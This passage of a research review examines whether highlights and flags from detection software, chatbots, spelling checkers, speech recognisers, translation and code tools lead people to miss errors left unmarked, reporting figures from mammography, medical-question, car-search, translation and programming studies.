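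Rarity may explain part of the damage in the first row. People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, and participants without software missed 0.7% of the cancers when half of the images had one but 10.2% when only one in 50 did. The software made cancers even rarer among the images it left unmarked, where 0.5% contained one, compared with 6.4% of the images with a box. Participants were right to expect very few cancers in unboxed images, but that expectation made them worse at seeing the ones that were there. Flags that work should have the same side effect on text, because they leave fewer errors in the unflagged part. The effect would presumably be smaller in the running example, where the error rate drops only from 10% to 4.7%, a far smaller change than in the laboratory. Participants with the software also judged five times as many images, spread over five sessions, so boredom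 may account for some of the misses.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked people's eyes to test whether CAD made them search less of an image. Their 47 participants, none of them radiologists, looked for a target in a noisy picture. For some of them, simulated software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other items. In the first experiment, this group missed unmarked targets more often than the group without the software missed equivalent ones. Drew told the trade news site AuntMinnie, for *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly cancelled out.

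In a second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was, whereas those in the first had mainly shown where to look. The new marks didn't improve performance, but they didn't significantly increase misses among unmarked targets. In both experiments, though, people with the software looked at a smaller share of the picture.

Marks do not always make radiologists search less. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that looked like AI output. When the box was correct, they took 4.9 seconds longer with it than without it and looked at about ten percentage points more of the lungs. The paper contrasts this with an eye-tracking study of mammography by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support looked longer at lesions, looked at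 less of the breast overall, and were more accurate. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a study of CT colonography, in which radiologists look for growths in scans of the bowel. The marks drew their eyes to growths sooner but also made them spend longer on each scan.

Matsumoto and colleagues, though, restricted their main analysis to X-rays with a correct mark, which are poorly suited to showing whether radiologists neglect what is unmarked. Their accuracy figures also include 12 X-rays that had a growth in the lung but no box. One radiologist got eight of these right without the software and two with it, while the other two improved slightly, from seven to eight and from five to seven. The one who got worse was the quickest reader, covered the least of the lungs, and agreed with the boxes (or their absence) 95% of the time. An average over the three would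 have shown a small drop and hidden the fact that one reader had mostly deferred to the software. With 12 cases per reader, the difference between them is only suggestive.

A person can also find an unmarked cancer but judge it harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that participants who found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when the box was in the wrong place, though the same laboratory has not found this in every experiment.

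### Modern AI that is wrong on purpose

Newer systems often give a verdict on the whole image as well as marking spots, and researchers have tested what happens when the verdict is wrong. Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, asked six radiologists to decide whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up scan. The radiologists read the set once without AI and three times with results that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made 12 of the results wrong. Four were false negatives, in which an abnormal X-ray was labeled normal, and eight were false positives.

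| Condition | Abnormal X-rays missed when the AI missed them | Normal X-rays sent for follow-up when the AI flagged them |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI verdict only | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI verdict only, radiologists told that nobody would keep it on file | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI verdict with a box around anything suspicious | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The false negatives are the results relevant to unmarked errors. Radiologists almost never missed these four abnormalities without AI, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when the AI wrongly reported the X-rays as clear. The low miss rate without AI rules out the problem Alberdi and colleagues had, that the abnormalities were too hard to see. However, four X-rays and six radiologists are a very small sample for estimating a percentage, and the session without AI came first.

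An all-clear for a whole X-ray is also more explicit than a missing highlight. Misses were significantly less frequent when the AI drew boxes as well as giving a verdict (20.7%, against 33.0% with a verdict alone), even though the X-rays it passed had no boxes. Perhaps the boxes on other X-rays gave the radiologists a clearer idea of what the AI was judging, but the experiment wasn't designed to explain the difference.

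*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is the study most often cited for over-reliance on modern AI in radiology, but it bears less directly on whether radiologists miss what the software leaves unmarked. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when that rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

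Those percentages combine ratings that were too high with ratings that were too low, so they mix false alarms with false reassurance. The radiologists also didn't rate the same mammograms without AI, so some of the drop may come from the cases themselves. Experience protected these readers somewhat, though far from completely, which conflicts with a simple reading of the British reanalysis, in which the best readers seemed to suffer most.

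### How totals can rise while unmarked cancers suffer

Screening programmes can find more cancers with software even if readers miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked. The break-even formula for errors in text also applies here. For example, if the software marks 850 of 1,000 cancers, and the share that readers find rises from 75% to 85% for marked cancers but falls from 40% to 20% for unmarked ones, they find 85 more marked cancers and 30 fewer unmarked ones, a net gain of 55.

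In studies of routine screening, the older software's gains and losses were about equal. NEJM Clinician summarised an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 American centres, 25 of which used the software. At those 25 centres, the share of cancers found didn't change, while the share of women called back rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In an earlier study of 43 centres, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after the software was introduced.

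Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, came closer to finding harm. Across more than 600,000 American mammograms, radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, which is well within the margin of error. But radiologists who sometimes used the software and sometimes didn't had about half the odds of finding a cancer when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). We would expect this if the software made radiologists miss more of the cancers it didn't mark. However, the study didn't separate marked from unmarked cancers. It also didn't assign the software to mammograms at random, so differences between the women could also explain the result.

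Some studies in clinical practice found a benefit, but their design couldn't have detected the harm. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), radiologists found 105 cancers on their own and eight more after looking at the software's marks. The software had marked only 86 of these 113, so the radiologists found the other 27 without its help. They recorded their own findings first, and the study measured how many cancers the marks added. This design couldn't show whether the radiologists had searched less carefully because they knew the marks were coming, and the total didn't include cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed.

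The strongest evidence for AI in screening is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, the best available measure of what screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

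The AI group had many more cancers found at screening but only slightly fewer found between screenings. Suppose the standard group had 100 cancers, about 74 found at screening and 26 between screenings. If the groups were the same size, a 12% reduction means about 23 cancers found between screenings in the AI group. Those were 19.5% of that group's total, so screening must have found about 95. The AI group therefore had roughly 21 more cancers found at screening and only three fewer found between screenings. Without AI, the other 18 or so might have been found at the next screening, much later, or never. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists with AI find more cancers, but much weaker evidence that they miss fewer of the ones that soon cause symptoms.

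The comparison also provides little evidence about what happens to an unmarked cancer. Each woman's mammogram went through only one of the two procedures, so nobody knows how the radiologists in the AI group would have judged the same unmarked cancers without the AI. The procedures differed in several ways at once. A cancer with a low risk score got neither marks nor a second reader, so even a clear rise in misses among such cancers wouldn't have shown that the first reader had become careless. Since the comparison was between whole procedures, the gain on other cancers could easily have hidden a modest loss on the few that the AI overlooked.

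The trial also couldn't show whether radiologists who get used to AI become worse at working without it, which would slowly lower the unaided rate that any such tool has to beat. There are signs of this in colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared Polish doctors' colonoscopies without AI before and after their centres introduced it for other patients. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients weren't randomised and other things may have changed over those months, but if AI caused the drop, the doctors' habit of relying on its marks had carried over to examinations without them.

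## Do readers of partly highlighted chatbot answers check the rest less?

People who build uncertainty flags want readers to check the rest less. Zhang and colleagues say the point of scoring individual spans is to let users verify the claims flagged as uncertain instead of rechecking the whole response. A drop in checking therefore doesn't prove harm. To prove harm, a study would have to compare how often people catch the same unmarked errors with and without marks elsewhere, as the best mammography studies did.

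Five experiments gave people highlighted AI answers, but none shows whether readers check the unhighlighted parts less. In four, the answers contained errors, but the papers don't say whether those errors were highlighted. In the fifth, the researchers made sure the error was highlighted. All five recorded people's judgments of whole answers, not of individual claims. They still show whether highlights change how much people believe, how much they check and how often they end up right.

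### More agreement but no more right answers

In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 Americans recruited online each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Most had a degree, and none had a medical job. Before deciding on each question, they read an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and they could open its links or search the web in a panel beside it. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some of the false statements were probably not highlighted, but the paper doesn't report which.

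The four groups of 48 got answers with the same content from the same model, but the screen showed uncertainty differently for each group. The baseline group saw no uncertainty information. The word-level group saw unlikely words shaded red, darker for higher uncertainty, and could change the threshold for shading. The step-level group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The answer-level group saw one score for the whole answer.

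| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 67.4% | 65.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | no significant change | 4.16 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 24.7% | 3.96 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | no significant change | 4.09 |

Shading the unlikely words made people agree with the AI more often, the opposite of what a warning should do. Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and agreement with wrong ones from 51.7% to 57.3%. Half of the answers were wrong, so the two rises cancelled out and accuracy stayed flat. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the same rates of agreement would raise accuracy from about 79% to 84%, though people would still accept slightly more of the wrong answers.

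An implied truth effect could produce this result. Most of the words in a shaded answer are unshaded, and a reader who takes unshaded text as sound will tend to accept the conclusion it supports. One of the wrong answers begins by falsely stating that spironolactone is FDA-approved for treating acne. That sentence repeats the question almost word for word, and a model usually assigns a high probability to each word of a phrase it is copying, so shading based on word probabilities may well have left most of the false claim unshaded.

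The study doesn't prove that this happened, because it didn't measure how much participants believed the unshaded claims. The extra agreement could have come from any part of the answer. Another study could test this by having readers mark the spans they doubt, as participants did in preliminary work for *U-Lens* (2026), a tool for managing uncertainty in long AI answers. Comparing how many unflagged spans readers mark when the tool's flags are shown and when they are hidden would directly measure belief in the unflagged text.

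The displays also differed in more than how finely they divided the answer. The word-level group could adjust a threshold and hover over any word for its exact score, which may have made the tool seem more trustworthy overall. Villavicencio and colleagues justify the differences by saying that each level needs its own method and visualization. That is reasonable for comparing products, but the differences make it hard to isolate a cause.

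If the unhighlighted text had misled people, we might expect agreement to rise most for wrong answers. The test for a difference between right and wrong answers (the interaction between display and correctness) wasn't significant. But in a separate table in the paper, agreement rose by about 11 points for wrong answers and about 6 for right ones, so the data don't rule out a difference. Confidence in the AI's answers barely changed, at 3.58 out of 5 in the baseline group and 3.62 in the word-level group. The rise in agreement could also be due to chance, because it only had to pass the usual 5% threshold and the paper compares three displays with the baseline on about ten measures.

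In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found the opposite with the same kind of highlight. They gave 400 people good and bad advice from GPT-4o equally often. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw the advice and answered again. One group saw words with a probability below about 37% in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink. The bad advice contained errors, but here too the paper doesn't report whether the highlights covered them.

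The table compares the two studies. From Bo and colleagues' study, it includes only the logic questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Study | Accepted right answers, without and with highlights | Accepted wrong answers, without and with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 82.7%, 88.6% | 51.7%, 57.3% |
| Bo and colleagues | 66%, 52% | 56%, 38% |

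Only the fall from 56% to 38% was significant, but the fall from 66% to 52% was similar in size, so highlights seem mainly to have made people follow the advice less, whether it was good or bad. On the bean-counting task, people were less likely to adopt helpful advice in full with highlights (30%) than without them (47%).

Bo and colleagues also tested a standard disclaimer and a version of the advice that withheld the final answer, and conclude that highlighting had the least effect on reliance of the three. That fairly summarizes the two tasks together, but on the logic questions highlighting cut the acceptance of bad advice about as much as withholding the answer did. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of how often people followed good advice to how often they followed bad advice, and only on the logic questions. People who saw highlights also rated the advice as less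 accurate and less helpful than people who saw it plain did.

The two studies may disagree because participants in the second had already worked out an answer, so a few red words gave them a reason to keep it. Participants in the first had no medical training and no answer of their own. Agreement with a whole answer reflects both doubt about the red words, which lowers it, and possible extra belief in the plain ones, which raises it. A rise or fall in agreement therefore doesn't prove whether an implied truth effect exists.

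### Fewer searches

Scoring each reasoning step did reduce checking. In the medical study, the step-level group searched the web on 24.7% of questions, versus 34.2% in the baseline group, and clicked links on 31.8%, versus 55.7%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI. Twelve people in this group verified nothing, compared with four in the word-level group.

The diagram put a score on every step, so missing marks can't explain this drop. A low score is an explicit reassurance, more like an AI reporting a chest X-ray as normal than like an unmarked patch of a mammogram. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a kind of internal verification instead of looking things up. The diagram itself may also have reduced checking. One participant gave a reason unrelated to uncertainty, saying they didn't check because the tool had already summarised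 all the key information.

Searching also seems to have dropped mostly on correct answers. People in the step-level group searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI answered correctly and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The second rate is almost the same as the baseline group's overall rate. They accepted 51.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 51.7% in the baseline group. By these figures, they saved effort where it was safe to, which Alberdi and colleagues call normative reliance.

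However, searching may not have helped much in the first place. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and one participant who reported carefully verifying everything on the web got only half of them right. If searching rarely exposes errors, doing less of it does little harm. The same drop could do more harm in a task where a search can readily give the answer, such as finding the year of a Nobel Prize.

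It isn't clear whether the step-level group trusted the AI more. In the paper's main analysis, their confidence in the AI's answers was 3.44 out of 5, the lowest of the four groups. In an exploratory analysis, it was 3.52, the highest, and the baseline group's was 3.24. Villavicencio and colleagues base an explanation on the exploratory figures without reconciling them with those in the main analysis.

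In the word-level group, whose display looks most like a typical uncertainty flag, neither searches nor link clicks fell significantly. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a doubling of the odds, so they could have missed a modest drop. But the baseline group checked often, which left plenty of room for a drop. Some participants said that the red words guided them to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise". One wanted to double-check when there were a lot of red words. This person was using the amount of red as a score for the whole answer, and someone who reads highlights that way might not check an answer with only one red word.

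### Less trust and less time

Most of the evidence on reading time and trust comes from a much larger experiment, which also doesn't directly test errors in plain text. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population, read nine answers collected from Google's AI search on topics including gun control, inflation and vaccines. The researchers noticed mistakes in two answers. The one on fighting inflation listed remedies for deflation, and the one on vaccines recommended a booster for a much narrower age range than its source did. They don't say whether the highlights covered these mistakes, and participants rated only whole answers.

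One group of 817 participants saw answers with highlights, and another group of 814 saw the same answers without them. The researchers placed the highlights by hand, although the paper describes them as showing the AI's confidence. They used green for statements with a valid reference and orange for claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. In the instructions, green meant that Google had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. By this report's definitions, the orange highlights were closer to error flags than to uncertainty flags.

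People rated highlighted answers 0.157 points lower on a seven-point trust scale and were less willing to share them. They also spent about five seconds less on each one, out of roughly 50. If over-trust explained the shorter reading time, trust should have risen, but it fell. Across the AI answers in the experiment, people spent 1.1 seconds less on an answer for each additional point of trust. By that measure, a drop of 0.157 points should have added a fraction of a second.

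The readers may have used the colours as a shortcut for filling in the ratings. They had no decision to make, they earned the same fee whatever they answered, and neither group had links to follow. Bo and colleagues raised the stakes by paying a bonus for correct answers, and their participants spent significantly longer on highlighted advice than on plain advice. In the medical study, the displays made no significant difference to time. Reading time therefore seems to depend more on the task than on any general tendency of highlights to make people careless.

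Li and Aral also varied the colours within the highlighted group. Some answers had both green and orange marks, while others had only orange, leaving the supported statements as plain text. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone, and willingness to share was 0.490 points lower. Removing the green would have changed little if readers took plain text to be as good as verified.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that readers treat any text without a warning as if someone had approved it. A weaker version could still be true. Orange marks may lower trust in the answer as a whole while making readers believe the plain sentences more than they would if nothing were marked, and a rating of the whole answer can't separate the two effects. Green marks may also have worked by offsetting the alarming look of the orange ones, whatever readers thought of the plain text.

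The two results together suggest that the orange-only version caused nearly all of the loss of trust. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the average loss of 0.157 and the gap of 0.338 imply that people trusted answers with both colours about as much as plain ones. However, the paper states that both versions lowered trust, and the exact split between them would resolve this discrepancy.

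### When the highlight is on the error

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment with almost no unflagged errors. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of cars and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants looked up the figures with an AI search tool.

Their first experiment, with 90 people and no highlights, showed how little people check a fluent answer. On a task where the AI tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, 47% of the people using it chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Thirty of the 51 people with the AI tool asked it only one question, and no one who received a wrong answer asked again about a particular car or measurement.

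The second experiment had 120 participants, three tasks and a tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. Another saw red highlights on any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. The last group saw the same red highlights, plus green ones on the remaining measurements. For the first two tasks, the researchers had secretly supplied the model with the true figures, so its answers were nearly always right and confident. For the third task, they withheld the figures from the first query only, so the first answer was often wrong, with the wrong number in red, and asking again would usually produce the right one.

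| Highlights | Chose the right car in the hard task |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Both kinds of highlighting doubled accuracy compared with the plain group, and both differences were significant. Highlighting helped by leading more people to ask follow-up questions. In the plain group, 19 people began both the second and third tasks by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question in either task. All 19 were right in the second task and wrong in the third. In the highlighted groups, 15 of the 31 people who began the third task that way followed up.

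The experiment shows that flagging an error helps people catch it, at least when a second question is enough to correct it. It can't show whether people catch errors that aren't flagged. By the third task, participants had seen two rounds in which numbers without a red mark were almost always correct. Someone who then saw a wrong number in plain text, or in green, would have had good reason to believe it. Spatharioti and colleagues could have tested this by leaving the wrong number unmarked for some participants, but they were studying a different question.

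The second task offers a small hint, because its answers were mostly correct and free of red highlighting. If highlights made people complacent about unflagged numbers, those who had them should have followed up less than the plain group. Five of 24 did follow up (21%), compared with at most two of 19 in the plain group (11%). But these numbers are tiny and combine the two highlighted groups, and people who almost never check can hardly check less. Highlights may be safest with readers like these, because they do so little checking unaided. A professional reviewer who would otherwise look up half the claims could cut back much further.

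The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of the share of errors that flags must mark to do more good than harm. If a right choice counts as a caught error, people caught 26% of errors without flags and 53% of flagged errors with red highlights. If highlights led them to miss every unflagged error, flags would have to mark more than 26/53, or 49%, of the errors. If people still caught unflagged errors at half the rate they did without flags, the threshold would fall to about 33%. Given the recall that Obeso and colleagues measured, word-probability flags like those in the car experiment might not mark even 33% of the errors in a long report.

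Flagging the error also didn't guarantee a right answer. More than four in ten people with highlights still chose the wrong car, and about half of those who asked for a direct comparison in the third task didn't follow up. In the medical study, two of the four wrong answers had whole-answer uncertainty scores of 87% and 75%, yet the people who saw those scores agreed with 55% of the wrong answers, slightly more than the baseline group. Readers miss some errors because they ignore a warning, and researchers who count only the final errors could mistake these for errors in unflagged text.

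Participants' ratings of the car tool's reliability reflected little of this. On a five-point scale, the plain group, which did worst on the hard task, gave it 4.1, the red-only group 3.8 and the two-colour group 4.0. The differences were not significant.

### Highlights that mark support

Highlighting the supported parts of an answer can make readers worse at spotting errors. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method in which a model marks the key facts in a question and marks them again where they reappear in its answer, so that readers can trace each fact back to the question.

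Half of the answers in the paper's test with readers were wrong, and many of the mistakes were probably in unhighlighted text, though the paper doesn't report where they were. Suppose a question says that a shop has 12 boxes of 30 pencils and sells 45 pencils a day. The answer would highlight "12 boxes", "30 pencils" and "45 pencils a day", all copied correctly. If the model then multiplies or divides incorrectly, the mistake is in the unhighlighted text between them.

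The researchers gave 63 students ten answers each to arithmetic and reading problems, with or without highlights, and asked whether each answer was correct. Students had two minutes per answer.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

With highlights, students were a quarter faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without them. The results varied a lot between students. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across students, the increase in wrong answers accepted is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance.

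These highlights mean the opposite of an uncertainty flag because they mark text that has a source. A reader who took a missing highlight as a signal would be more suspicious of the plain text and catch more of its errors, but the students caught fewer. They can't have missed those errors because they read a missing highlight as approval, so the result is not evidence of an implied truth effect.

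Two other explanations fit better. The highlights may have drawn attention to the copied facts and away from the reasoning between them, much as arrows pointing to tanks led people to overlook a more important target nearby. If so, uncertainty flags carry the same risk, since a coloured word attracts the eye whatever the colour means. Or the highlights may have made the answers look well supported. Li and Aral similarly found that reference links raised trust in AI answers by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, and that replacing a valid link with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference. This second risk applies less to uncertainty flags, because a red or orange flag doesn't make an answer look well supported, but it could apply to the green marks that some tools add beside them.

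Nguyen and colleagues point out that real models are right more than half the time, and they estimate that highlights would improve readers' overall accuracy. On their figures, that holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, readers judging 1,000 answers would wrongly reject about 140 correct ones with highlights and 190 without. With highlights, they would also accept about 45 wrong answers instead of 28.

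## Do translators, programmers and other editors overlook unmarked errors?

Edits show which words a person changed, so researchers can check whether an unmarked error in the draft remains in the finished version. This makes editing a better test than the chatbot studies, in which participants judged whole answers. Editors have also worked with imperfect marks for decades, starting with the wavy underlines in word processors.

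### Spelling checkers and dictated text

Around 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word. The letter contained five errors that Word's spelling and grammar checker underlined, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct phrases that it underlined anyway. Some students worked with the checker on and the others with it off.

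Students with high verbal scores on their admission tests left nearly twice as many unmarked errors uncorrected with the checker on as with it off, which erased their advantage over students with low scores. The team had expected the checker to mislead weaker writers most. Both groups also made more correct phrases wrong when the checker was on. For the 33 undergraduates, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that strong writers averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while weaker writers averaged 12.3 and 17. These appear to be totals, which would include errors that students introduced because of false marks as well as errors they missed.

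The strongest participants seemed to lose the most, as in the reanalysis of the British mammography trial. Galletta's team took the verbal scores from university records, so luck on the letter can't have affected who counted as a strong writer. But each of the four groups had only about 16 students, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Speech recognition is a closer match to uncertainty flags because the software marks words by its own confidence. The most useful measurement is in Vertanen and Kristensson's 2008 paper, *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*. Sixteen people dictated short paragraphs and then clicked on every mistake they could find in the transcript. In half of the trials, a red underline marked the words the software was less sure of. The line was too pale to see when the software's confidence was above 90%, so the researchers counted those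 words as unmarked. They used the same rule to sort the errors in the transcripts shown without underlines.

| Errors found | Plain transcript | Underlined transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with confidence of 90% or less (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with confidence above 90% (not visibly underlined) | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

In plain transcripts, people found the errors that underlining would mark about as often as those it would miss, so the unmarked errors weren't harder to see. This answers Strigini and colleagues' objection about comparing marked and unmarked cases. With underlining, the share of errors people found rose by 11 percentage points for marked errors and fell by 11 for unmarked ones.

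Only the gain was statistically significant. The result for unmarked errors (p = 0.085) implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 2. Vertanen and Kristensson also split the errors only after finding no overall benefit, which makes this a weaker test than one planned in advance. Their best estimate is still a substantial loss. The underlines didn't save participants any time either. They took 9.7 seconds per transcript with underlines and 9.0 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

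The underlines needed a recall above 10/21, or 48%, to do more good than harm under the break-even formula. The overall detection rates imply that the underlines covered about 62% of the errors, which explains why the net gain was small and non-significant.

Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but its confidence scores still miss many errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine modern systems in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Even with the best threshold for each recording, which nobody could know in advance, the flags caught an average of 36% to 64% of errors, and roughly half of the flags were false alarms.

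The same team had 36 German speakers correct transcripts while the audio played, with no chance to replay it. Participants cut the error rate by 47% without flags, by 48% with flags on about 4% of the words, and by 45% with flags on 13% to 21% of them. With the sparser flags, the odds that someone would change an error were 2.64 times as high if it was flagged. Since the overall reduction in errors hardly changed, participants may have paid more attention to flagged errors and less to the others. But the flagged errors may have been easier to notice anyway, and the paper doesn't compare how often people corrected the same unflagged errors when other words were flagged and when none were.

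Kuhn and colleagues told participants that unflagged words could be wrong. Of the 16 people who commented on the flags, seven said they had started to ignore them. Someone who ignores the flags won't take a missing flag as a sign that a word is correct, but also loses the help the flags could give.

Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested an audible flag by playing transcripts aloud and slowing down where the software was unsure. Listeners detected 12% more errors, in relative terms, than when the whole recording was slow, and took 11% less time. The 12% figure covers all errors, so listeners could still have caught fewer of the errors in words played at normal speed.

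### Translators with highlighted drafts

Professional translators often correct machine drafts, and *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlights help them. The team recruited 42 professionals to work on translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch. Six produced reference corrections, 24 did the main editing task, and 12 graded the results.

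The 24 main translators edited the same 51 documents, with three translators in each language assigned to each of four displays. The first had no highlights. The second highlighted whatever at least two of the three reference translators had changed, as a stand-in for an excellent tool. The third highlighted text picked out by a model trained on translation errors that people had marked. The fourth used uncertainty flags, highlighting the words whose probability varied most when the team ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off.

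The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, for example by deleting a "not", swapping two numbers or corrupting an acronym. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. The paper reports an improvement of 16 to 20%, meaning percentage points.

It isn't clear that marking these errors caused the improvement. The uncertainty flags covered all 13 errors in both languages and the trained model's highlights covered 62%, yet both groups corrected 60%. If marking the errors had helped, the first group should have corrected more. Only six translators used each display across the two languages, so some of the difference may come from who was in which group.

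The appendix lists the planted errors one by one, including three that the trained model left unmarked in both languages:

- All six translators without highlights corrected a piece of added text, but only three of the six who saw the model's highlights elsewhere did.
- One of six corrected a wrong acronym without highlights, and two of six did with them.
- Correction of another acronym rose from 0% to 25%. But that acronym was in the same passage as a second planted error, and the paper gives identical figures for the two, so they may be an average.

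If we leave out the third error, translators corrected 7 out of 12 without highlights and 5 out of 12 with them. That is far too little data to show whether highlights made anyone overlook unmarked errors.

### How much translators edited the plain text

The study has much more data on ordinary edits. Sarti and colleagues matched each set of highlights against the edits of translators who had seen none. This shows whether translators change the same unhighlighted passages less often when there are highlights nearby.

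The paper gives the share of highlighted text that translators edited, and how many times higher that share was than for plain text. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the edit rate for plain text:

edit rate outside highlights = edit rate inside highlights / ratio of the two

For Dutch translators with the highlights based on human corrections, this is 26% / 4.33, or 6%. For Dutch translators who saw no highlights, the same plain text gives 28% / 2.55, or 11%. The table shows results for all the displays, and its last column gives the average number of major errors that graders found in a sample of each translator's finished work.

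| Language and source of highlights | Plain text edited, highlights hidden | Plain text edited, highlights shown | Major errors left, without and with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, human corrections | 3% | 8% | 19, 6 |
| Italian, trained model | 4% | 14% | 19, 28 |
| Italian, uncertainty | 4% | 11% | 19, 42 |
| Dutch, human corrections | 11% | 6% | 24, 32 |
| Dutch, trained model | 12% | 7% | 24, 30 |
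| Dutch, uncertainty | 12% | 8% | 24, 18 |

The Dutch figures seem to fit the concern that flags make reviewers neglect unflagged text. Translators who saw highlights edited the unhighlighted text a third to nearly a half less than those who didn't, while their edit rate inside the highlights was only two to four points lower. But in the Italian figures, translators who saw highlights edited the unhighlighted text roughly three times as much. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part.

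A simpler explanation is that each figure comes from only three people. The team put a fast, an average and a slow translator in each group, and the paper breaks down the edits by speed. The average-speed Dutch translator without highlights changed 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media posts, while the other three average-speed Dutch translators changed about 8% and 12%. The fast and slow translators without highlights edited about as much as others of the same speed. The apparent neglect of plain text in Dutch may therefore only reflect one unusually heavy editor in the comparison group.

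Fewer edits also don't necessarily mean more missed errors, because many edits are matters of taste. Dutch translators with uncertainty flags edited the plain text less than those without highlights and left fewer major errors. Italian translators with the same kind of flags edited the plain text much more and left more than twice as many. (The error counts cover highlighted and plain text together, so they can't show where the remaining errors were.)

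None of the displays made translators consistently faster. In a questionnaire, most said the highlights hadn't influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some said that after noticing unhighlighted errors, they ended up "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". The students whose gauge alarm often failed had reacted the same way.

### Highlighted code

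Programmers who use AI do similar editing, because the model's code often needs changes before it works. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed solution by Codex, an early code-writing model. Each programmer had up to ten minutes per task, and saw no highlights in one task and a different kind of highlight in each of the other two.

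The first kind of highlight marked every token that Codex had given a probability below about 0.69. The second marked tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when fixing the same code earlier. Both kinds covered about the same amount of code. The probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as the name of a new variable, while the highlights based on past edits mostly fell on real mistakes.

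| | No highlights | Word probability | Past edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

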